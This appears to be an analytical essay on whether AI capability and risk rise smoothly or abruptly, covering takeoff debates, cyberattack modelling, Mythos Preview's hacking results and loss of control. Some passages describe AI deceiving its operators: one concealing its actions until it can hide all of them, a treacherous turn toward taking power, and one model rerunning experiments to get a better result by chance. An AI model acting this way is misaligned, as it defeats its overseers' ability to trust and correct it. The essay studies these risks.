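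Finally, the jump could partly be an artifact of the benchmarks, since a company can tune its models, even unintentionally, to the tests it runs in-house. An outside measure could have checked this, but METR's had already reached the limit of what it could measure. An early version of Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours that overlaps almost entirely with the interval for Opus 4.6.

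### Models since April 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. ProPakistani reports that it scored 161 on the public index, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. This gave Anthropic the lead for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, but it was a very small step for the industry. The table compares five record-setting models with a line that starts at OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and rises at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year.

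| Model | Release | Score | Steady line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 136.6 | 0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 144.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 161.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 166.9 | +7.1 |

Two months after the alarm over Mythos Preview, the public record was exactly on the old trend, but five months later it was well above it.

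The growth from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 also allows a rough test of Anthropic's two slopes. Fable 5.2 would have scored about 167 at the old rate of 14 points a year, 173 at 28.8, and about 189 at 67.4. It actually scored 174, so the larger estimate looks wrong. A faster pace, close to double the old one, fits this score much better than a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. The score is also evidence that the speed-up wasn't purely a product of internal benchmarks, since the public index doesn't use them.

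This test has only two data points, and Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, and Epoch later raised it to 169. If Fable 5's score has also risen by three points, the gain since June shrinks from 13 points to 10, still well above the six that the old trend predicts. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is "just one data point".

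The faster pace also doesn't reveal its cause. AI research tools could be speeding up progress, or Anthropic could have had a delayed doubling of its own pace. Once Anthropic took the lead, that doubling would raise the industry's pace too, as OpenAI's did in 2024. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether a company that has already doubled its pace does so again. GPT-6 Astra's 169 is above the steady line whichever month it came out, which is weak evidence that OpenAI has sped up too, but the margin could be as small as two points, which is within the error.

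### How a steady trend arrives in jumps

Developers improve their models continually, but outsiders see those improvements only when a model is released, so they experience progress in steps rather than as a smooth trend. The size of each step differs from one observer to another.

Suppose four companies all improve by 14 points a year, and each releases one flagship model a year, with the releases spaced three months apart. The industry's record then rises by 3.5 points every quarter, which looks gradual. Customers of any one company see no improvement for a year and then a gain of 14 points. By the rule of five points per doubling of task length, their new model can handle tasks seven times as long as the old one could. A company that led in spring may be ten points behind by winter, even though it is improving at the same rate as its rivals. By Globaia's count, the actual record has passed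 from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4.

Restricted releases make the steps in publicly available capability less even. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, largely because of its hacking ability, so most people couldn't use a model of that class until two months later. A government that learns about models when they go on sale sees a later and larger jump in capability than one that can test them inside the company.

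Like other averages over many tasks, the index can also hide a leap in one field, so a regulator worried about a particular ability needs a measure of that ability. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, for example, it led in mathematics with 170 but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Even for general capability, a regulator who wants warning before models reach some level has to allow for the steps between successive models. At the trend rate, the last model below that level will typically be up to 3.5 points short of it if new models come out quarterly, and up to 14 points short if they come out yearly. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above the trend, so a margin based only on the average step would have been too small.

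## Would AI that speeds up AI research make progress discontinuous?

People have set the pace of AI progress so far, with growing help from their own tools. If AI systems took over the research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and recent trends would be a poor guide to future progress. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and they have argued about its speed since at least 2008.

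The argument often confuses fast progress with discontinuous progress. Progress is discontinuous if capability skips intermediate levels, and fast if it passes through all of them in a short time. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that is still dangerous to ski down. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of all jobs (weighted by economic value) to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Progress in this forecast is continuous, but all of it happens within about four years.

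### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The classic case for a sudden takeoff is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), which compares an AI that improves its own thinking to someone who reinvests the interest on a bond. Reinvesting produces compound growth, while spending the interest leaves the gain the same every year. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to peter out quickly or to explode ("go FOOM"). Takeoff would happen at a pace people could follow only if the returns to research diminished at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

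The essay also gives reasons to expect jumps. A slowly improving AI might take over or rent thousands of times more computers within minutes, much as adding uranium to a pile can make it supercritical. Yudkowsky expected another discontinuity when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbook. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA but have nothing like our technology. He said this only lightly suggests a threshold, because humans and chimpanzees have had time to diverge in many ways.

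Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in the essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay. Before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, Christiano reasoned, someone will build a slightly worse version that changes the world almost as much. He proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, against about 3% now, so even his slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards.

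The test measures speed, so even smooth growth can fail it. An exchange in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. When the two are equal, total output is twice the human level, and a year later it is four times that level, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before the two were equal, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so total output nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Takeoff therefore barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling would come before it, so takeoff would count as fast.

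Yudkowsky mostly disputed the claim that slightly worse AI would have almost as much effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the impact. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide all of them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval causes most of the delay. These examples concern how effects depend on capability, which is what the risk curve describes, and they would hold even if capability grew slowly.

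Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution never selected for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness at every step, so a nearly finished AI should be much more useful than a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky answered that this explains why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. Christiano seems to be right about AI systems that companies sell, since customers pay for intermediate versions. It's much less clear that he is right about abilities that nobody is trying to sell, such as concealment. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

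### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides appeal to history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, tried to count past jumps in progress. It compared each advance in a measure, such as bridge length, with the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

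Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. In total, 63 events caused 88 discontinuities. In many cases, though, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Only ten events produced a discontinuity of a century or more that clearly broke with the past, and these affected 12 of the trends, or 32%. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound because they looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. The paper assumes that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8%.

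Some of the jumps came from smooth trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes gained speed and range for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly that far without stopping. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone following both trends could have seen the jump coming. The jump to nuclear weapons came instead from a newly discovered source of energy and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its strength.

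AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to ten or more years of progress in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the AlexNet system won a major contest in 2012. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems, because measuring jumps in years makes them look small in a field that improves quickly. If AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, an overnight thousandfold gain would be about ten doublings, or five years of progress, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity.

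### The feedback loop in numbers

In 2013 Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down the return it expected on investment in intelligence, so that evidence could count against it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, does this with a single number:

r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

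Software here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods and data. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips stays fixed. The number r then determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, in three steps:

1. Doubling software efficiency multiplies the cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easy discoveries come first.
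2. After each doubling, the same chips can do twice as much research per day.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

This factor is 1.35 at r = 0.7, so progress slows, and 0.85 at r = 1.3, so progress accelerates. The table's figure of 30 days for the first doubling is an assumption.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
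| 2nd | 40 days | 30 days | 26 days |
| 3rd | 54 days | 30 days | 22 days |
| 4th | 73 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 5th | 98 days | 30 days | 16 days |
| Total for five | 296 days | 150 days | 112 days |

If the pattern in the r = 1.3 column continued indefinitely, infinitely many doublings would fit into 203 days. Physical limits would stop the process before then, because r must fall towards zero as software approaches the best the chips allow. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

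The threshold in r is sharp, because growth slows over time when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. But capability still passes through every intermediate level in both cases. Values of r close to 1 also give similar results for a long time. The first five doublings take 162 days at r = 0.95 and 141 days at r = 1.05, so someone living through them could hardly tell whether r was above or below 1.

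This widens Yudkowsky's keyhole. Only r = 1 exactly gives steady exponential growth, but people care whether takeoff lasts months or decades, which also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes six months instead of 30 days, the runaway process at r = 1.3 lasts 3.4 years instead of 203 days. For about the first two and a half years, this process would be behind one with r = 0.7 whose growth keeps slowing but whose first doubling took 30 days.

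### Is r above one?

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. For computer vision, Epoch AI's median estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its central estimates for related fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised these figures to allow for improvements that efficiency measurements miss, such as better prompting and new abilities, and reached a best guess of about 1 to 4.

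But the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers may have needed the new hardware to find them. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while at 2, a process that starts with a 30-day doubling grows without limit within 102 days. This range is too wide to support a much stronger conclusion than theirs, which is that a software explosion is "at least decently likely".

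*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution. In the baseline model they substitute well, which would permit an intelligence explosion. When the model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI models, the estimated elasticity falls to about zero. An extra million AI researchers would then achieve almost nothing without more chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, and the opposite results from two reasonable models are another reason not to rely on either.

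If a shortage of computing power kept research effort constant, the division by two in step 3 would disappear. At r = 1.3, each doubling would then take 1.7 times as long as the last, rather than 0.85 times, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

The usual reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, or work on methods that need few large ones. This restores the division by two only if useful experiments come to need less compute, which won't happen if they always have to be as large as the newest model.

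AI could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could catch bugs before an experiment runs, concentrate on the most promising ideas and stop each run as soon as the important results are in. They argue for this effect but have not measured it, and better judgement can't shrink an experiment that has to be large.

Training time could also slow progress, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a thirtyfold gain, developers could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to put toward a larger model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

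All of this assumes that AI does all of the research, but what happens as AI nears that point also matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour among the possible bottlenecks, alongside computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. In a simple case where people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. If people must do a hundredth, the limit is a hundred times. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the limit enormously, and progress could appear to jump when automation is complete.

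Whether progress would be discontinuous depends on how quickly the tasks that only humans can do disappear. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of such tasks by μ%. With μ = 1, doubling the technology halves that share, which doubles the speed limit in the simple case above. Progress then speeds up steeply but without a jump. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute about computing power.

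### How much AI is speeding up research now

The best-documented company figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that scored well above the company's trend line in April. In an informal opt-in poll, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI help. The 130 responses varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic has acknowledged that quick reactions to such a question are unlikely to be reliable.

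Anthropic estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up overall progress less than twofold, because research also needs computing power. It says doubling the pace would take a gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what has been observed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The difference matters because, in its safety policy, Anthropic treats AI that doubles the pace of progress as a threshold for stronger concern.

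One way to compare the two estimates is to assume

speed-up = uplift^e

where e is a constant. If fortyfold uplift gives a twofold speed-up, e is about 0.19, and the surveyed uplift speeds up progress only 1.3 times. Greenblatt's figures imply an e of about 0.40, and an uplift of 5.6 would then be enough to double the pace. On one view the threshold is far off, and on the other it is one good model away.

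The estimates may conflict less than this suggests, because e need not be constant. If computing power and labour matter equally and substitute poorly, a rule such as

speed-up = 1 / (1/2 + 1/(2 × uplift))

gives 1.6 for an uplift of four and 1.95 for forty. That is fairly close to both estimates. Under this rule no amount of extra labour quite doubles the pace unless computing power grows or experiments get cheaper. The equal weights are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones.

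Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It argued in part that people had made the advances behind the model without significant AI help. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the company kept the details secret, and the company has an interest in the answer. Anthropic also investigated early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found the contributions real but smaller than they first seemed. In one session, the model reran the same code in about 160 experiments to try to get a better measurement by chance. In a separate survey, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

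Newer models have probably raised the uplift since April, but a high uplift isn't enough for an explosion. The feedback loop requires each new model to speed up research further. If AI help doubles the speed of research and then stays at that level, the trend steepens only once. Outsiders can't tell how far the loop has progressed at Anthropic because of the redactions in METR's October assessment.

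### Time on the steep part

A faster takeoff gives societies less time to respond to rising danger, but it does not determine how the danger depends on capability. If most of the rise in risk were spread gradually over ten doublings of software efficiency, software alone would take five years to produce that rise at today's pace, which Forethought estimates at one doubling every six months. If the first doubling took 30 days, the same gradual rise would take 4.4 years at r = 0.7, 300 days at r = 1 and 162 days at r = 1.3.

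Faster progress can still raise the risk at a given level of capability, because people have had less time to patch software, stockpile vaccines or learn to control the systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where safety advances at a steady rate, faster AI progress widens the gap between capability and safety that creates the danger. This moves the risk curve and can change its steepness, but it doesn't necessarily make risk jump at any point.

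How fast risk rises over time is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a sharp threshold. At today's pace, a sharp threshold one and a half doublings wide would take nine months to cross. The ten-doubling ramp would take about as long if software doubled every month.

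## Can smooth progress in capability cause a sudden rise in misuse risk?

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. Even if models improve steadily, a small improvement could make misuse much more dangerous. An attack may fail until a model can do every step of it or act faster than the defenders, and it may stay rare until it costs little enough for many people to try. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, which researchers can test in simulated networks.

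### Attacks that need every step to succeed

The formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to test scores, p^n, also gives the success rate of an attack with n steps that each work with probability p. A 32-step attack succeeds 3% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, 19% if each works 95% of the time, and 72% if each works 99% of the time.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps to take over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. So the average rose by about a third while complete takeovers went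 from none to three. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

By the formula, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 60% when the success rate per step improves only slightly, from 96.3% to 98.4%. But each overall rate comes from only ten attempts, so the 95% intervals are wide (7% to 65% and 26% to 88%), and chance could explain the difference.

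The formula also fits the results only loosely. If every attempt ended at the first failed step, an average of 16 completed steps would imply that Opus 4.6 finishes all 32 steps in 22% of attempts, but it finished in none of its ten. Ten failures in a row would have a 9% chance, so this could be bad luck, or a few steps could be much harder than the rest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which may be closer to the number of real obstacles. A model stuck at one hard step can improve a great deal when it learns that step.

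Compounding alone doesn't make a sharp threshold: if error rates halve with each model generation, the rise from 10% to 90% success again takes a little over four generations. It is much faster for an attacker who can try again and needs to succeed only once:

| Attempts | Error rate per step for a 10% chance of success | Error rate per step for a 90% chance of success | Generations between them |
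|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.33% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 4.8% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 19.3% | 11.1% | 0.8 |

With 100 attempts, the attacker's chance of success goes from low to high in less than one model generation, even though the model improves smoothly. This holds only if the attempts fail independently and nobody notices the early ones. A model that lacks a necessary skill, for example, will fail all 100 times. The table also covers only attackers with a single target. A gang that attacks thousands of companies once each can expect a number of victims proportional to the success rate per attempt, so its harm follows the slower curve in the first row.

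### Faster and cheaper attacks

Intruders also have to get through before anyone stops them. Suppose a network has four layers of defence, and at each layer the intruder must break through before the defender raises the alarm, with both taking a random amount of time. If both are equally fast on average, the intruder gets through all four layers 6% of the time. An intruder a quarter as fast as the defender succeeds 0.16% of the time, and one four times as fast succeeds 41%. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a more detailed model and finds that the chance of a breach depends strongly on relative speed, especially when there are few layers.

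If AI makes attackers and defenders both twice as fast, this calculation doesn't change. Defenders can also slow attacks down by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts, and attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms. So AI's speed may help attackers less than it first appears.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that weak targets are plentiful but a shortage of skilled criminals has limited the number of cyberattacks. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor login. Many such companies have been safe mainly because attackers didn't think they were worth the effort.

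Suppose breaking into a small company would bring in $20,000, and each attempt costs $5,000 in labour. At a 19% success rate, the criminal expects to take $3,800 per attempt and loses money on average. At 72%, the expected takings rise to $14,400, and every company of this kind becomes worth attacking at about the same time. Cutting the cost of an attempt below $3,800 would have the same effect even if the success rate stayed at 19%.

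How sudden this is depends on how much targets differ. Suppose the cost of an attack halves with each model generation. If the cost at which an attack becomes worthwhile varies only twofold between companies, they all become targets within one generation. If it varies 10,000-fold, the change takes about 13 generations. The wider range seems more realistic, because a bank is worth far more to a criminal than a dental practice is. Attackers' budgets also differ, so large gangs may be able to afford a method that only governments can afford today long before individuals can.

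### An argument from catastrophe theory

These mechanisms can make the risk curve steep but not discontinuous. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes conditions for a true jump using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual change can push a system abruptly into a different state. For example, a ball resting in a dip in the ground stays there as the dip slowly gets shallower, then rolls a long way at once when the dip disappears.

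In Perrier's model, the ball's position x is some property of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is. The shape of the ground depends on a control parameter α, and the dip disappears at a critical value α_c. Harm Y is zero below that value and can be enormous above it. The main theorem is that for very large losses y,

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) shrinks towards zero as y grows. If this is right, preventing a huge loss comes down to keeping α below α_c.

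But the model assumes the jump, and Perrier offers no data showing that AI systems behave this way. He also leaves open whether α stands for computing power, the strength of attacks on a model's safeguards, or something else. The worked example also contradicts the theorem. It uses the landscape V = x³ − αx, where the critical value is zero and the dip lies at x = √(α/3). Below the threshold, this landscape has no dip and therefore no safe state. Just above it, the dip is very close to zero, so harm grows quickly but continuously, whereas the theorem requires x to be infinitely large there. If x then falls as α rises further, huge losses occur only in a thin band above α_c, and the equation fails.

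A weaker result still holds. Harm is zero below α_c by assumption, so the chance of a large loss can't exceed the chance of crossing α_c. This bound would be useful to someone who already knew that a threshold existed and what to measure, but it gives no reason to think that a threshold exists.

### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it judged that the model's hacking skills had improved sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested this by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

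Point Estimate's earlier analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, found almost no jump. It pooled the public cyber results and estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of the trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. It also noted that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 of 32 in its best run on the simulated network, so finishing all 32 steps was a smaller advance than it sounded.

Much of the disagreement arises because testers used different versions of the model and tests of different difficulty. Some early results, including the institute's first ones, came from a weaker version than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Point Estimate's strongest evidence against a jump was CyberGym, a set of known software flaws on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the test's maximum score, which would hide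 any gap between them. The gap was large on two newer, harder benchmarks. Epoch's estimate is therefore better, although the bottom of its range is close to the top of Point Estimate's.

The AI Security Institute also found that progress had sped up, though it couldn't tell whether the speed-up would last. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, so the institute could no longer use those tests to find the model's limits.

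Epoch's index mostly measures exploitation, or turning a known flaw into a working break-in. The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic offered partners in its Project Glasswing programme up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much effort. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already run several AI tools on the code, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models.

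Data on security fixes in the Firefox browser partly separate the two explanations. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to 65 a month in early 2026, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 and new software for directing the search. In April there were 423. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) credits testing with Mythos Preview for 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in one release. Better search methods and a better model both seem to have contributed to the increase.

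The largest difference was in exploitation. Wiblin notes that Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for one version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview produced 181. A lead of a few months on a trend line can therefore mean a ninety-fold difference in results, which is how smooth progress could cause a sudden rise in danger. However, Wiblin withdrew an earlier description of the model as able to break into "almost any computer on Earth". The AI Security Institute also couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

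### Attacks since the wider release

No cyber catastrophe followed the general release of Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, but reported attacks involving AI have increased. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 27 such attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 figure. The number roughly tripled the year before, so the annual totals show no sudden acceleration.

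AI's role in these attacks has changed faster. AI carried out attack work itself, alone or with some human direction, in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and growing interest in the subject probably inflates them.

Other evidence points to a steeper rise in the second half of the year. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's analysts counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, against an average of eight a month in 2025. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. For the first time, the analysts also saw attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes people at a small conference predicting a severely hostile internet within 6 to 12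 months. It was written in October, after researchers used AI to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though none caused major disruption. Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems, but the speed, persistence and low cost of the attacks are new.

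This fits the cost mechanism better than the idea that one model crossed a threshold. The attackers mostly used freely available tools, some of which can run on several models, and the rise came months after Mythos Preview. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the danger is small. As Wiblin points out, the safeguards may be working, attackers may be slow to adopt new methods, or victims may not have discovered the worst break-ins yet.

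### When defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more. In their model, a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. The expected number that only the attacker has found is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

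where A and D are the numbers of flaws that the attacker and defender find on average, up to N. Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides work equally hard. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if both find everything, nothing is left to exploit. Risk rises and then falls, with no jump in either direction.

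The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each side's discoveries are unrelated to the other's. If both sides use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the model predicts. But it also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. By late May 2026, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many were still within the usual 90-day period for fixes, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

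A small change to the model shows how much this matters. If both sides find x flaws and defenders fix only a fraction f of theirs, the number left for the attacker is x × (1 − fx/N). With N = 100:

| Flaws each side finds | All fixed | Half fixed | 14% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 86 |

Risk starts to fall only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find, so AI that is better at finding flaws increasingly favors attackers until repairs catch up. The poorly defended companies that Murphy and Stone discuss are a particular problem, because a fix doesn't protect a company that never installs it.

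More investment does not always end up favouring defenders. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race in which the defender's own spending on AI raises the attacker's returns, so an early defensive advantage can shrink. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect missile defence to be an exception to their pattern. If defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor hits half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through however many the attacker launches, so damage increases as both sides add missiles and interceptors.

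Defending against biological weapons may be more like defending against missiles than like securing software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. If so, the risk may not fall again as AI improves.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

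Biological attacks, unlike most cyberattacks, require practical work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

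Only about nine people finished, so the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect. A simple calculation from those numbers gives a 95% interval that ranges from AI help cutting the completion rate by four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

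It is also weak evidence about later models. Suppose a project requires three tasks, and a novice succeeds at each one 40% of the time. The whole project then succeeds 6% of the time. If better help raises the success rate on each task to 80%, the project succeeds 51% of the time. Almost nobody would finish in a trial at the lower end of that curve, or in a trial of models that would never be much use in a laboratory, so a low completion rate doesn't show which case applies. Since August 2025, the highest score on Epoch's general index has risen by the equivalent of nearly five doublings of task length. Nobody knows how much of that gain carries over to helping someone with hands-on laboratory work.

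People with some laboratory training may also be further along the curve than the novices in the trial. Repeating the experiment with late-2026 models and including trained participants would reveal more about how risk changes with capability than a larger trial of the 2025 models.

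## Would loss of control come at one point or build up gradually?

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct. Unlike misuse, it does not require anyone to want to do harm. There are two main accounts of how it could happen. In one, a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) behaves well until it is strong enough to take power. In the other, people hand more and more of the economy and government to AI until they can no longer take it back. The first account seems to imply a sharp threshold and the second a gradual rise in risk, but several researchers who describe gradual causes expect the final loss of control to be sudden.

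### Before and after

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a sudden loss of control the "treacherous turn". A weak AI with goals its developers would reject has good reason to cooperate, because otherwise they would shut it down or retrain it. It turns on them only once it expects to win. Until then, smarter systems could cause fewer accidents for years, and developers would conclude that smarter AI is safer. They would keep believing this until AI reached the level where smarter systems become more dangerous.

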